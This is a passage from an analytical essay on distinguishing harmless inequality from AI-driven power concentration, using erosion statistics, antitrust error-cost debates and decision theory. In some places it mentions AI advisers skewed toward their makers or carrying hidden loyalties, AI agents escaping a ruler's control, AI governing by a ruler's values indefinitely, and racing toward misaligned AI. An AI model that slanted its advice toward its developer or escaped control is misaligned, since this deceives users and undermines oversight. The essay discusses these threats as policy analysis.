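But AI could also weaken part of the old link. Rau and Stokes think inequality leads to erosion partly because voters who feel left behind turn to leaders who attack elite institutions. Voters whose incomes rise 3% a year may feel less resentment, even as the gap between them and the owners of AI widens. Past figures would then overstate the danger from angry voters and understate the danger from a state that no longer needs them. Data up to 2020 cannot show which error would be larger.

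Inequality could also exceed anything in the record. If full automation made incomes as unequal as American wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 75, Rau and Stokes's simplest formula would put the chance of erosion at about one-half. But that estimate extrapolates well beyond the most unequal country in their data.

The people gaining power can also affect what everyone else knows. 80,000 Hours calls this "epistemic interference" and lists several forms of it:

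- Companies and officials could keep their AI capabilities secret, sometimes with the fair excuse that disclosure would leak sensitive information.
- They could use AI to lobby each legislator with a personalised campaign.
- AI advisers could favour the firms that built them, either because the firm trained them to or because nobody thought about how their training might skew them.
- Progress could be so fast that only those with the best systems could follow it. This would require no deceit.

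80,000 Hours imagines a president who proposes to block a merger between two leading AI companies. The council that oversees AI runs its economic models on one of the companies' systems, and the models predict collapse if he blocks it. When people ask their AI advisers, most of which the two companies built, the advisers defend the merger persuasively. The president drops the proposal. A government in his position could look hard for evidence of domination and find only reassurance.

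Such interference mostly hides real cases, since well-controlled firms have less reason to mislead anyone. Suppose that in the illustrative example it reduces the real cases caught from 72 to 50 and leaves the 252 false alarms unchanged. The government then misses 50 cases instead of 28, and the chance that a country with no alarm is eroding rises from 4% to 7%. An alarm would still be some evidence of erosion, but a government should be less reassured by the absence of one when the evidence comes from the firms it is investigating.

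Expert ratings offer only partial protection. Researchers already dispute how well these ratings capture trends in democracy, and the experts rely on much the same public information as everyone else.

Even without AI, people often can't agree on whether a leader threatens democracy. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "regime uncertainty" and argues that it divides democracy's defenders, separates them from the wider public and can discourage people from voting. Someone trying to gain power may therefore only need to keep the public unsure, rather than convince them that all is well.

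Governments also have little time to tell the two apart. Laebens judges declines over five years, which is tolerable when a spell lasts nine years on average, but in the imagined country five years would cover most of the fall in workers' share of income. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority. The paper treats telling helpful AI assistance from harmful loss of human influence as an unsolved research problem, so a government can't assume that a better test will arrive before it has to decide.

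### Measures designed for AI

Researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on power directly, but most of their instruments would not tell benign relative decline from emerging concentration.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. One of the 24 risks was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its definition covers the concentration of both power and resources and mentions inequality as a result.

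On average, the experts gave this risk an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-wide damage to democratic norms. The average might therefore combine one expert's estimate for lost income with another's for a permanent dictatorship. The experts also rated inequality and unemployment as a separate risk, at 11% with precautions, but the figure for power still includes unfair distribution.

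So the survey shows that many experts are worried, but it gives little help in choosing between a transfer remedy and a control remedy. It would have been more useful with separate questions about how likely people are to lose income and how likely they are to lose the means to hold AI's owners to account.

In 2025, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a measure that deals with power more carefully. They warn against reducing power to resources such as money. Instead they would describe the power that one party has over another along several dimensions, including:

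- its resources and the means it has of using them,
- which parts of the other's behaviour it can affect, and by how much,
- what using this power costs it, and what complying or refusing costs the other party.

The costs are close to what is needed to diagnose domination. If a firm can pressure a ministry at little cost and the ministry can refuse only at great cost, the ministry is vulnerable to domination whatever the firm's share of national income. The index also allows for harmless inequality. Kim and colleagues don't aim for a score of zero, because they think some differences in power are desirable, such as a government's greater power to make rules for companies.

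But the index is still only a design. Kim and colleagues have completed the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building indices, and they leave the choice of indicators and data to a future panel. They also restrict the index to what they call episodic power, meaning power that someone exercises, so it could give the kindly master a low score until he stopped being kind.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index and reports pilot results for AI providers. The index rates how much providers let others participate, and how transparent and accountable they are. When evidence is missing, it gives one score that counts only verified practices and another that leaves out the unknown items. This is a sensible way to score secretive firms, but a provider could publish everything the index covers and still have customers who can't leave.

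Whether a country is classed as a democracy or an autocracy is not a much better guide. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help authoritarian rule and finds that their dangerous features, such as centralised personal data and gaps in oversight, do not correspond closely to the type of regime. The systems don't have to be especially advanced either. A country can hold fair elections while its agencies build the tools that a later government would need in order to end them.

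### Signs that separate them better

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone predicting disaster from concentrated power has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A government can turn this into a test by checking whether those means still work. Three questions seem more useful than the distribution of income:

- *Can people leave a supplier?* A ministry that can move its work to another AI firm within weeks is not at its supplier's mercy. The OECD finds that firms have repeatedly contested the lead in AI models, which is encouraging, but that computing power, data and skills are highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, so a customer who changes model supplier may still depend on the same chips.
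- *Do courts and legislatures still win against the powerful?* V-Dem's experts already rate whether governments obey the high court and whether the legislature investigates them in practice. A government could ask the same about AI firms, for instance whether they hand over records and obey rulings that cost them money. Democracy Without Borders, summarising V-Dem's 2026 report, says that the legislature's power to constrain the government was the worst-affected part of American democracy and reached its lowest point in over 100 years.
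- *Do people pay for misconduct?* In his interview Schechtl says that some of the very richest are simply above any consequences for what they do. What matters is whether the penalty exceeds the gain, and whether it reaches the people who made the decision.

These questions match the definition of domination much more closely than income shares do. A party can't interfere with people at will if they can leave it or a court can stop it, and it doesn't act with impunity if it is regularly penalized for its abuses. Two firms could take the same share of national income and differ on all three points.

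But nobody has tested how well these signs would predict the outcome of an AI-driven power shift. V-Dem also uses some of them to measure erosion, so by the time courts start losing power, the concentration may be well advanced. Losing the ability to leave a supplier may be an earlier warning, because it can happen to a ministry before anyone has broken a law.

The signs can mislead too. A firm that no one has punished may have behaved well, or it may be too powerful to punish. Prosecutors who bring only easy cases will win most of them, even if they never dare to sue the largest firms. A firm that knows what the government is watching could lose a few minor cases on purpose. Checks made before anything goes wrong would be harder to fake. For example, a ministry could run its services on another supplier's systems for a week without notice, and a regulator could demand records from firms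 it picks at random.

Using several signs together would help a good deal if their errors were independent. Suppose each sign in the illustrative example were right 72% of the time. If a government checked two signs and both pointed to erosion, the chance that it was real would be about 42%. If it checked three and all pointed to erosion, the chance would be about 65%. But a government that insisted on all three would miss 63 of the 100 real cases. And if the same firm could influence the ministry's technical advice, the court's evidence and the newspapers' reporting, the signs would tend to be wrong together, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of erosion.

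### Applying the signs to the imagined country

Consider two versions of the imagined country, with the same income figures and regular elections in both.

In one version, the tax office quarrels with its AI supplier over the price and moves to a rival in six weeks. The high court orders another of the three firms to open its records, and the firm complies. When a manager slows a newspaper's AI service after a hostile article, the firm has to pay far more than it could have gained, and the manager loses his job. Most people have fallen far behind the owners of AI but can still hold them to account. This looks like benign relative decline, and breaking up the firms would probably be a response to a false alarm.

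In the other version, the tax office asks for bids and neither rival responds. The firm facing the court order delays for two years, until the legislature changes the law in its favour. The newspaper's service fails in the week before an election, no other firm will take the paper on, and no one ever finds out why. A larger monthly payment to every household would not change any of this.

A real government would more likely find a mixture of good and bad signs. The tax office might be able to move and the firms might obey the courts, while nobody investigates what happened to the newspaper. If the signs were independent and each were right 72% of the time, one bad sign and two good ones would lower the chance of emerging concentration from 10% to about 4%, while two bad signs and one good one would raise it to about 22%. But one well-documented case may be more informative than this calculation,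 so the government should find out why the newspaper lost its service and whether either of the other firms was free to take it on.

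## The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed case

Suppose the government of the imagined country investigates the newspaper's loss of service and still can't tell what happened. It has to decide, based on what it knows, whether to treat the case as domination, and either decision could be wrong. Which it should choose depends on how much harm each mistake would do, who would suffer it, and whether the harm could be repaired.

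### What a false alarm costs

In the version of the country where the tax office can change supplier in six weeks and the firms obey the courts, suppose the government mistakes inequality for domination and splits each of the three firms into three. Training a leading AI model is a huge fixed expense, so nine firms must each pay what three paid before, or spend less on training. Customers pay more or get worse models, and pension funds that hold shares in the firms lose money. If investors expect lower returns, they will fund fewer data centres, and by Albrecht's reasoning about capital, wages will eventually be lower too.

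Manne (2020), in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, argues that a wrongful ruling against one firm deters every other firm that might have tried something similar, and that this harm is worst in innovative markets, where new practices are common and judges understand them least. These losses are hard to measure and easy to exaggerate because they consist of products that were never built. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, cites evidence that competition usually does more for innovation than monopoly profits do, because firms innovate to escape their rivals. On that view, a mistaken break-up might do much less harm than Manne fears, and could even speed up innovation.

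A false alarm also leaves the original problem unsolved. People in benign relative decline have a shrinking share of income, and a break-up doesn't give them any money. If the fight over the break-up occupies a government for several years, they may wait that long for a transfer that would have helped them at once.

Most of this harm is partly reversible. A later government can admit the mistake and let the parts of a broken-up company merge again, although the engineers will have moved elsewhere and the lost years can't be recovered. Throughout, the people harmed can still complain, sue and vote.

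### The scramble for power

Harm can also arise before the government acts. 80,000 Hours warns that if people come to think everyone else is trying to consolidate power, they may try to seize it first.

A false alarm could bring about the takeover it warned of. In the imagined country, a minister might announce that one of the firms is planning to take over the state. The firm has no such plan, but it now expects the government to confiscate its systems, so it hides its best models and cultivates friends in the army. The opposition party realizes that whoever confiscates the systems will control them, and starts making plans of its own. Each of these moves is defensive, but to the others it looks like proof that the minister was right.

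80,000 Hours gives no historical cases, so the size of the risk is unknown. A true alarm could start the same scramble, but there would then be a real danger to weigh against it. The guide recommends less accusatory language ("power concentration" rather than "power grabs") and work that a would-be ruler can't easily use, such as auditing AI models for hidden loyalties. It also warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

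### Dispersing AI and keeping it safe

Unlike breaking up a soap company, breaking up an AI company might make its product more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that spreading AI more widely is no more automatically safe than concentrating it, because someone still has to monitor what the most powerful systems can do.

One worry about racing is that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each AI lab gains by reaching very advanced AI before the others but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds. In the model, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, which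 leaves more time for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, as long as the number of labs doesn't itself change the industry's total risk at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own risk, the labs may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario, and he set how strongly labs respond to competition so that they would race at the speed he had assumed. His results are therefore better evidence that a break-up could raise risk than of how much it would.

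The harm from breaking up a leading firm may also depend on timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms whose AI can advance beyond what safety research can handle. In the pattern it describes, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader can stop and wait. Two evenly matched firms both pause if their AI is only a little beyond the safe level, and both race if it is far beyond. If real firms behaved like this, splitting a leader into equal parts might do little harm early on but a lot of harm later.

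*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar among human volunteers playing a racing game. Volunteers are only roughly comparable to companies, but a break-up usually leaves more firms trailing.

In theory, making firms share their discoveries would slow AI research, while splitting them into secretive rivals would speed it up. Gan reasons that if every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace. But his model covers only the danger of AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It leaves out deliberate misuse, such as someone downloading a published AI model and using it to design a virus.

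That risk is also very hard to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once anyone can download a model, safety updates become infeasible because the developer no longer controls the copies. If a government ordered the three firms to release their best models and then found out that the firms had been harmless, it could not recall the models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments may not need to intervene in AI built outside the big companies if it stays well behind the best systems and defences improve. That is a reason to worry less about old models, but not about the forced release of the newest ones.

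But having several developers also offers protection. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several in the race to build AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. A single project would end racing among western developers, though perhaps not with China. It might be easier to guard against theft, but thieves would also want its secrets more. With several projects, engineers at one can expose wrongdoing at another, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up, so the rest of the world gets to use them. A single project's rules could include checks and balances, but its leaders could drop a rule more easily than they could ignore a competitor.

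Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because of the risk from concentrated power, though it calls the whole question very uncertain. However, it compares one project with a few, while a break-up in the imagined country would replace a few with many. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum post about the dangers of any single dominant project, suggests that having several could remove much of the concern. If most of the protection comes from the second and third developers, going from three to nine would add a lot of racing but little safety from domination. The country might do better to make sure that its three developers really compete.

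Some control remedies avoid the problem. An audit doesn't change the number of firms, and a speed limit on every firm, like the common rule in Gan's model, would reduce racing.

### What a missed case costs

In the other version of the country, where no rival would take on the tax office, the government sends every household a monthly payment and leaves the firms alone. For some years, people may not notice that they have lost the ability to do anything if the payments stop, because their incomes are rising and the payments arrive on time.

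Almost everyone would lose their political voice. 80,000 Hours counts this as a harm even under a well-meaning ruler, partly because justice and political power matter in themselves. A small group would also impose a narrower set of values and might never have to question them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by imagining that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

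Rulers who face no checks have also done terrible things. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, according to 80,000 Hours, and even decent rulers have no reason to stay decent once their position is secure.

The guide gives three reasons for hope but finds none of them particularly compelling. AI might make a society so rich that people live very well without any say in how it is run. The people in charge might sincerely want to improve the world. And a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to torture dissidents, because much repression is an attempt to stay in power. This last point has some merit, but a ruler has to become secure first, and until then he has every reason to be brutal. Even afterward, how well people lived would depend on him, as a slave's life depends on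 even a kind master.

How long a missed case lasts depends on entrenchment. Tyrannies have ended in the past when workers stopped work, crowds filled the streets, soldiers changed sides, the ruler died or a foreign army arrived. AI could weaken each of these:

- Strikes have no force when the economy runs without workers.
- Advanced AI might let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on anyone, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.
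- Dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and hold off uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how one could replace them with drones and robots designed to obey him completely.
- A ruler still dies, but 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could go on governing by his values indefinitely.
- If one power controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign army.

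Someone who thinks all five are likely will see a missed case as a loss for every later generation, none of whom had a vote on it. If people could still remove the rulers after five years, the harm would be five years of domination, which is bad, but many countries have recovered from domination at least as bad.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous AI agents may break the law or act against the regime, and automation will leave a growing number of citizens unemployed and aggrieved. A ruler who can't trust his robot soldiers is not entrenched, but his subjects may not be any freer. AI agents that escaped his control would not necessarily return power to the public. And angry crowds have often succeeded because the soldiers facing them were reluctant to shoot, which an automated police force might not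 be.

### Easterbrook's case for tolerating monopoly

People have long argued about a similar pair of mistakes in antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels. A court can forbid a business practice that helps customers or permit one that harms them. Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, held that the law should keep down the total of three costs: harmful practices that courts permit, useful ones that they forbid or deter, and the expense of running the system. He thought this meant that courts should usually acquit in doubtful cases. He gave three reasons, which have deeply influenced American courts.

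Most cooperation between businesses is beneficial. If 5% of arrangements of some kind are harmful and courts get 10% of cases wrong, they will condemn about twice as many beneficial arrangements as harmful ones. Most alarms about democratic erosion are false for the same reason.

Second, a monopoly tends to correct itself, unlike a court's mistake. "Monopoly is self-destructive," he wrote, because its high prices attract rivals, though he admitted that this could take a long time. A mistaken ban binds every other firm that might use the practice, and people who profit from the ban will defend it. Companies accused of breaking it will usually deny having done so rather than explain why the practice was a good idea, so judges rarely hear the argument that might change their minds.

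Easterbrook's third reason is that forbidding a useful practice can easily cost more than tolerating a monopoly. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and competing firms sell 100 units at that price. A monopolist raises the price to $11 and sells 90. The ten customers who stop buying lose about $5 in total, because each valued the product at between $10 and $11. The other 90 pay an extra $90 in total, but the firm receives it, so economists usually treat it as a transfer rather than a loss. A practice that made the product only six cents cheaper to produce would save more than $5 on the 90 remaining sales.

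Easterbrook approved of the ban on cartels that fix prices and offer nothing in return. In most other cases, he wanted courts to ask first whether the accused firms had market power. Three firms that supply nearly all of a country's AI labour might well have that power, so even he would not necessarily have dismissed a case against them. But he also cited research suggesting that three substantial rivals are enough to make collusion impossible or very unstable.

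### The replies of Baker and Hovenkamp

Baker, another law professor, accepts the method but thinks its conservative users apply it with mistaken assumptions. He says economic theory does not support the idea that three firms, let alone two, are enough for competition.

Baker is most persuasive when he disputes the claim that monopolies correct themselves. General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox did lose their dominance, but mostly after decades. Easterbrook asserted that cartels rarely last five years. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average, and enforcement rather than competition ended 80% of them. Dominant firms also act to keep rivals out. The *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper with a local monopoly, obstructed a radio station that threatened it, and Microsoft shut out web browsers that might have weakened its hold on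 operating systems.

Court mistakes can also be shorter-lived than Easterbrook feared. Baker cites two bad Supreme Court precedents that the Court abandoned after seven and ten years. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), a defence of the original argument, gives a good counterexample in the ban on agreements that set a minimum retail price, which the Court took nearly a century to drop. Baker answers that the Court had weakened the ban within a decade, and it is not clear that the ban was a mistake. A study he cites found that after the federal ban ended in 2007, prices tended to be higher and sales lower in American states that no longer had a strict ban than in states that kept one.

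Wrongful acquittals can also persist in the law. Lower courts repeatedly allowed drug companies to pay rivals to delay selling cheaper versions of their medicines, until the Supreme Court intervened in 2013. These deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

Baker also objects to how Easterbrook's followers estimate how common harm is. Studies may find that a practice is usually harmless because the law already deters firms from using it harmfully, in which case they provide little evidence about what would happen if the law were relaxed. The cases that enforcers bring are also not a random sample, because enforcers choose the ones that look suspicious.

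Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, adds that the economics behind Easterbrook's argument was already in decline when Easterbrook wrote. Economists were finding that models of imperfect competition described real markets better than models in which competition nearly always prevails. Hovenkamp thinks American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s as a result, and that the framework survives mainly because firms that profit from weak enforcement promote it. Even if he is right about the firms' motives, that doesn't show the argument is wrong. The evidence of harm is also unsettled. Carlton (2023) agrees that the gap between prices and costs appears to have grown but notes that economists dispute by how much.

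Neither side has a decisive test. *The Easterbrook Theorem* concedes that it is very difficult to check whether wrongful convictions cost more than wrongful acquittals. Lambert thinks the method of adding up error costs is sound, but calls the claim that wrongful convictions systematically cost more "questionable". The dispute has weakened the presumption in favour of acquittal much more than it has weakened the method.

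### From monopolists to rulers

Easterbrook was writing about prices, and his premises fare differently when the thing at stake is political power.

Most AI-driven power shifts may well be harmless, just as most of the country-years that Rau and Stokes studied were free of democratic erosion. But Baker's point about deterrence applies here. The governments of those countries still needed their soldiers and taxpayers, and erosion might be much more common where a government doesn't need them. In any case, the share of shifts that are harmless affects how often false alarms and missed cases will happen, but we can't tell from it which mistake is worse.

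The claim about self-correction changes most. High prices attract rivals because anyone with enough money can enter the market and take the monopolist's customers. Misrule also creates demand for an alternative, and many people would like to supply it, but a ruler can imprison them and ban their parties. A company that wants to keep out rivals has to find a way around the law or persuade the state to help, whereas a ruler already controls the state.

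If an alarm was false, the courts and elections were working, and people can use them to undo the remedy once they realise it was a mistake. If the government missed a real case, the institutions needed to correct the error may have stopped working. With political power, a mistaken remedy is therefore more likely to be temporary than a missed case, the reverse of Easterbrook's view that tolerated monopolies fade while wrongful bans last.

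An AI company that has not captured the state is somewhere in between. Its profits attract rivals, and Easterbrook's reasoning holds to the extent that they can get chips, data and money. It fails when the company can get the legislature to change the rules in its favour, as one firm did in the bad version of the imagined country.

The premise about the size of losses is also weak when applied to power. In the example of the $10 product, the $90 that moved from customers to the monopolist didn't count as a loss, because one side gained what the other lost. That is reasonable for money, up to a point, but with power the transfer is itself the harm. A coup harms voters even though the general gains the power they lose. Easterbrook also acknowledged in a footnote that firms spend resources on getting and keeping monopolies, so the total loss could be much larger than usually calculated, but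 he set this aside as too difficult to measure. A regime that wants to stay in power spends heavily on informers, propaganda and police, which do harm beyond the money spent on them.

### Reasons to fear the false alarm anyway

Even so, a missed case is not always worse than a false alarm, because the concentration might never have gone that far. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a future in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the whole world, and says its likelihood depends on how fast, large and concentrated the burst of progress is. If progress is slower, or if several developers make it at about the same time, a lead may disappear before the leader can use it to control anyone. Companies are also a long way from that kind of control. 80,000 Hours points out that none today earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

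Existing institutions might also cope better than pessimists expect. Voters, journalists, legislators and rich people outside the AI industry have power now and will fight to keep it from newcomers, as long as they can tell what is going on. If a government waits, these groups may therefore do some of its work.

Easterbrook's warning also applies fairly well to control remedies, which can become permanent too. Suppose the imagined country sets up an agency that can veto any new AI model. The agency acquires staff and a budget. The three firms adapt to its rules, soon notice that new competitors can't afford to, and begin to defend the agency. Ten years later, the original fear may have proved groundless, but the agency will still be there for any government that wants to use it. Unlike a break-up, which happens once, a power to license or forbid lasts as long as somebody finds it useful.

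### When each mistake would be worse

A missed case is the worse mistake if the people gaining power would become entrenched before rivals, courts or voters stopped them, and if a control remedy would have prevented that entrenchment. The second condition is easy to overlook. A break-up that left the same few shareholders in charge of all nine pieces would cause most of the harm of a false alarm and do little to stop the concentration of power.

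A false alarm is worse than a missed case if acting now would do something irreversible and the government could still act later almost as easily. Ordinary economic losses are rarely irreversible, but releasing a model that helps people make weapons is, and so is starting a race that ends in catastrophe. If the danger from racing were anywhere near the level Gan assumes, even a modest increase in it might outweigh a considerable chance of domination, because a catastrophe could kill the people the remedy was meant to protect. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny should worry much more about entrenchment.

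In the version of the imagined country where the tax office moved to a rival in six weeks, the government has time to wait, and a mistaken break-up would probably do more damage than another year of watching. In the version where no rival would bid and the legislature changed the law for one firm, waiting looks much more dangerous. The choice of control remedy matters in both versions because some remedies can't be reversed. If the firms turn out to be harmless, the legislature can repeal an unnecessary audit requirement within a year, but it cannot recall a model it forced them to publish.

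## Rules for choosing when the diagnosis is uncertain

A government can have a fair idea of what each mistake would cost and still not know which one it is about to make. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules for this situation, and they don't always agree. The disagreements are easiest to see with numbers, so suppose the government of the imagined country has four options with these losses:

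| | Benign relative decline | Emerging concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Transfers only | 2 | 90 |
| Break-up | 40 | 20 |
| Mixed package | 8 | 45 |

The numbers are invented. Each represents the total loss, including lost income, lost freedom and the expense of running the remedy, so lower is better. The mixed package combines disclosure rules, audits, portability (a customer's right to take data and work to another supplier) and wider ownership of the firms. Its loss is small if the firms turn out to be harmless, and if they are dangerous, its loss is half that of transfers but more than twice that of a break-up.

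The government can rule out doing nothing, because transfers do better under both diagnoses. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls this the principle of admissibility. Each of the other three options has some merit.

### The threshold for acting

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, the average of its possible losses weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability of emerging concentration, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − p) + 90 × p for transfers and 40 × (1 − p) + 20 × p for a break-up.

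There is a shortcut for comparing two options. Let F be the extra loss from acting needlessly and M the extra loss from failing to act when action was needed. Acting costs an extra F with probability 1 − p and saves M with probability p. It is therefore worth doing if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

For the choice between a break-up and transfers, F is 40 − 2 = 38 and M is 90 − 20 = 70, so the threshold is 38/108, or about 35%. A government with only these two options should break up the firms if it puts the chance of emerging concentration above that threshold, even if it thinks the firms are probably harmless. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

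The package has the lowest expected loss when p is between 6/51 (about 12%) and 32/57 (about 56%). Below that range, transfers do better than the package, and above it, a break-up does. At p = 25%, for example, the package's expected loss is about 17, compared with 24 for transfers and 35 for a break-up.

So the government doesn't need a precise probability. Two ministers who put p at 20% and 50% disagree widely about the firms, but both should vote for the package. The figures for democratic erosion give some idea of how evidence could change the government's choice. A government that starts at 10% should narrowly prefer transfers. An alarm that raises the probability to 22% should move it to the package, but not to a break-up.

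Easterbrook's approach to antitrust rests on the same reasoning, but Manne admits that in most antitrust cases judges know neither how likely the possible consequences are nor how large they would be.

### Choosing without a probability

A century ago the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they can't. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses what regulators should do about such uncertainties. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. The probability that three AI firms will come to dominate a country is somewhat less hard to estimate, but no one has a record of similar cases to base it on.

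One rule is to treat both diagnoses as equally likely. At 50%, the package has an expected loss of 26.5 and the break-up 30, so the package is the better choice. Sunstein calls this approach arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone could split emerging concentration into three possibilities, according to whether a firm, a minister or an alliance of the two is gaining power. Treating all four possibilities as equally likely then puts the chance of emerging concentration at 75%, which makes the break-up the better choice without any new evidence about the firms.

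Two other rules need no probabilities. The simpler is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this maximin because they usually state it as maximising the minimum gain. The worst losses are 90 for transfers, 45 for the package and 40 for the break-up, so under this rule the government should break up the firms.

The other rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one for the condition that turned out to be true. Transfers are best under benign relative decline, with a loss of 2, and a break-up is best under emerging concentration, with a loss of 20. Subtracting those gives the regrets:

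| | Benign relative decline | Emerging concentration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers only | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Break-up | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Mixed package | 6 | 25 | 25 |

The package has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret favours it. The two rules give different results because even a government that correctly diagnosed emerging concentration would lose 20. Maximin counts this unavoidable loss against the package, while minimax regret measures only how much better the government could have done.

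### If domination is ten times as bad

Someone who expects a missed case to end in permanent domination will think the losses in the right-hand column of the first table far too small. Suppose they are all ten times as large:

| | Benign relative decline | Emerging concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 |
| Transfers only | 2 | 900 |
| Break-up | 40 | 200 |
| Mixed package | 8 | 450 |

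The package now has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 1% and 11%. Above that, the government should break up the firms, so an alarm that raised p from 10% to 22% would change the best choice from the package to a break-up. Minimax regret now favours the break-up too, because the package's largest regret has grown from 25 to 250, while the break-up's is still 38. Maximin still favours the break-up.

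The package still halves the loss that transfers would leave, but half of a very large loss is still very large, so the package stops being robust when the harm is bad enough. The minimax-regret choice changes to the break-up well before a tenfold increase, once the losses from emerging concentration are a little over one and a half times those in the original table.

A moderate remedy is a good choice only if domination would be bad but not enormously worse than a needless break-up. Anyone who chooses one therefore still has to judge how bad domination would be.

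### Whether to act on a best guess

Savage argued that a reasonable person's choices should fit some set of probabilities, even if these only measure personal opinion. A minister who refuses to estimate p but votes for transfers over the package is acting as though p were below 12%. It seems better to say this openly, so that colleagues can dispute the number.

A policy can be best on one guess and terrible on others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, identify this as the main worry behind attempts to replace expected loss in long-term policy. The problem is fairly mild in the original table. A government that guesses 10% when the right figure is 15% chooses transfers instead of the package, which raises its expected loss by less than 2. Small errors near a threshold add little expected loss because the two options are nearly equal there.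 In the tenfold table, a government that guesses 1% when the right figure is 20% also chooses transfers, but this raises its expected loss by about 110.

Savage himself allowed for vagueness. He imagined an adviser reminding him that he believed in personal probabilities and that, by his own estimate, another option had a lower expected loss than the cautious one he preferred. He answered that he might not know his own mind well enough to rely on the estimate. Most ministers would surely feel the same about p.

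### The case for minimising regret

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) thinks policy analysts often make assumptions they can't defend in order to get a single answer. He recommends minimax regret when they have no credible probabilities, because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever turns out to be true. Maximin doesn't guarantee this, because an option can have a tolerable worst outcome and still be much worse than the alternatives most of the time.

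Savage made a more limited case for the rule, which he thought acceptable when the largest regret from its choice was small compared with those from other serious options. Someone with information favoring another option can then be told that it could lead to much greater regret than the cautious choice. By that standard the rule is not very convincing in the original table, where the package's largest regret of 25 is not much below the break-up's 38. It is more convincing in the tenfold table, where the break-up's largest regret is 38, compared with 250 for the package and 700 for transfers.

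Savage also adapted the rule for groups whose members agree about how bad each outcome would be but not about how likely it is. Each member estimates how much worse each option is than his own first choice, and the group picks the option for which the largest of these gaps is smallest. Suppose one minister puts p at 5% and another at 70%. In the original table, the first prefers transfers and the second a break-up. The package is an acceptable compromise because the first considers it only about 3 worse than transfers and the second only about 8 worse than a break-up. With tenfold losses, the rule no longer favours the package. The first minister would prefer the package and consider a break-up only 18 worse, but the second would consider the package 165 worse than a break-up.

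This is an attractive way to settle a cabinet dispute, but Savage called it "flagrantly undemocratic". If fifty ministers put p at 5% and one puts it at 70%, the result is the same as if one minister held each view. Savage also said that group members might lie about their opinions to get their way.

Adding an option nobody wants can also change the rule's choice, a stranger defect that Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with identifying. Suppose an official proposes seizing the three firms, with a loss of 200 if they are harmless and 5 if they are dangerous. The lowest possible loss under emerging concentration then falls from 20 in the original table to 5. The package's largest regret rises from 25 to 40, while the break-up's stays at 38. The rule now favours the break-up over the package, even though nobody would choose seizure, whose largest regret is 198.

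Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck after hearing that the butcher also has goose. He thought it meant that minimax regret can't be said to find the *best* option, but he was less troubled by it in a group, where a new proposal can reasonably shift a compromise. In a government, this effect would also give officials a reason to propose extreme measures they don't believe in. In the 1971 preface to his second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of the statistical school he had left.

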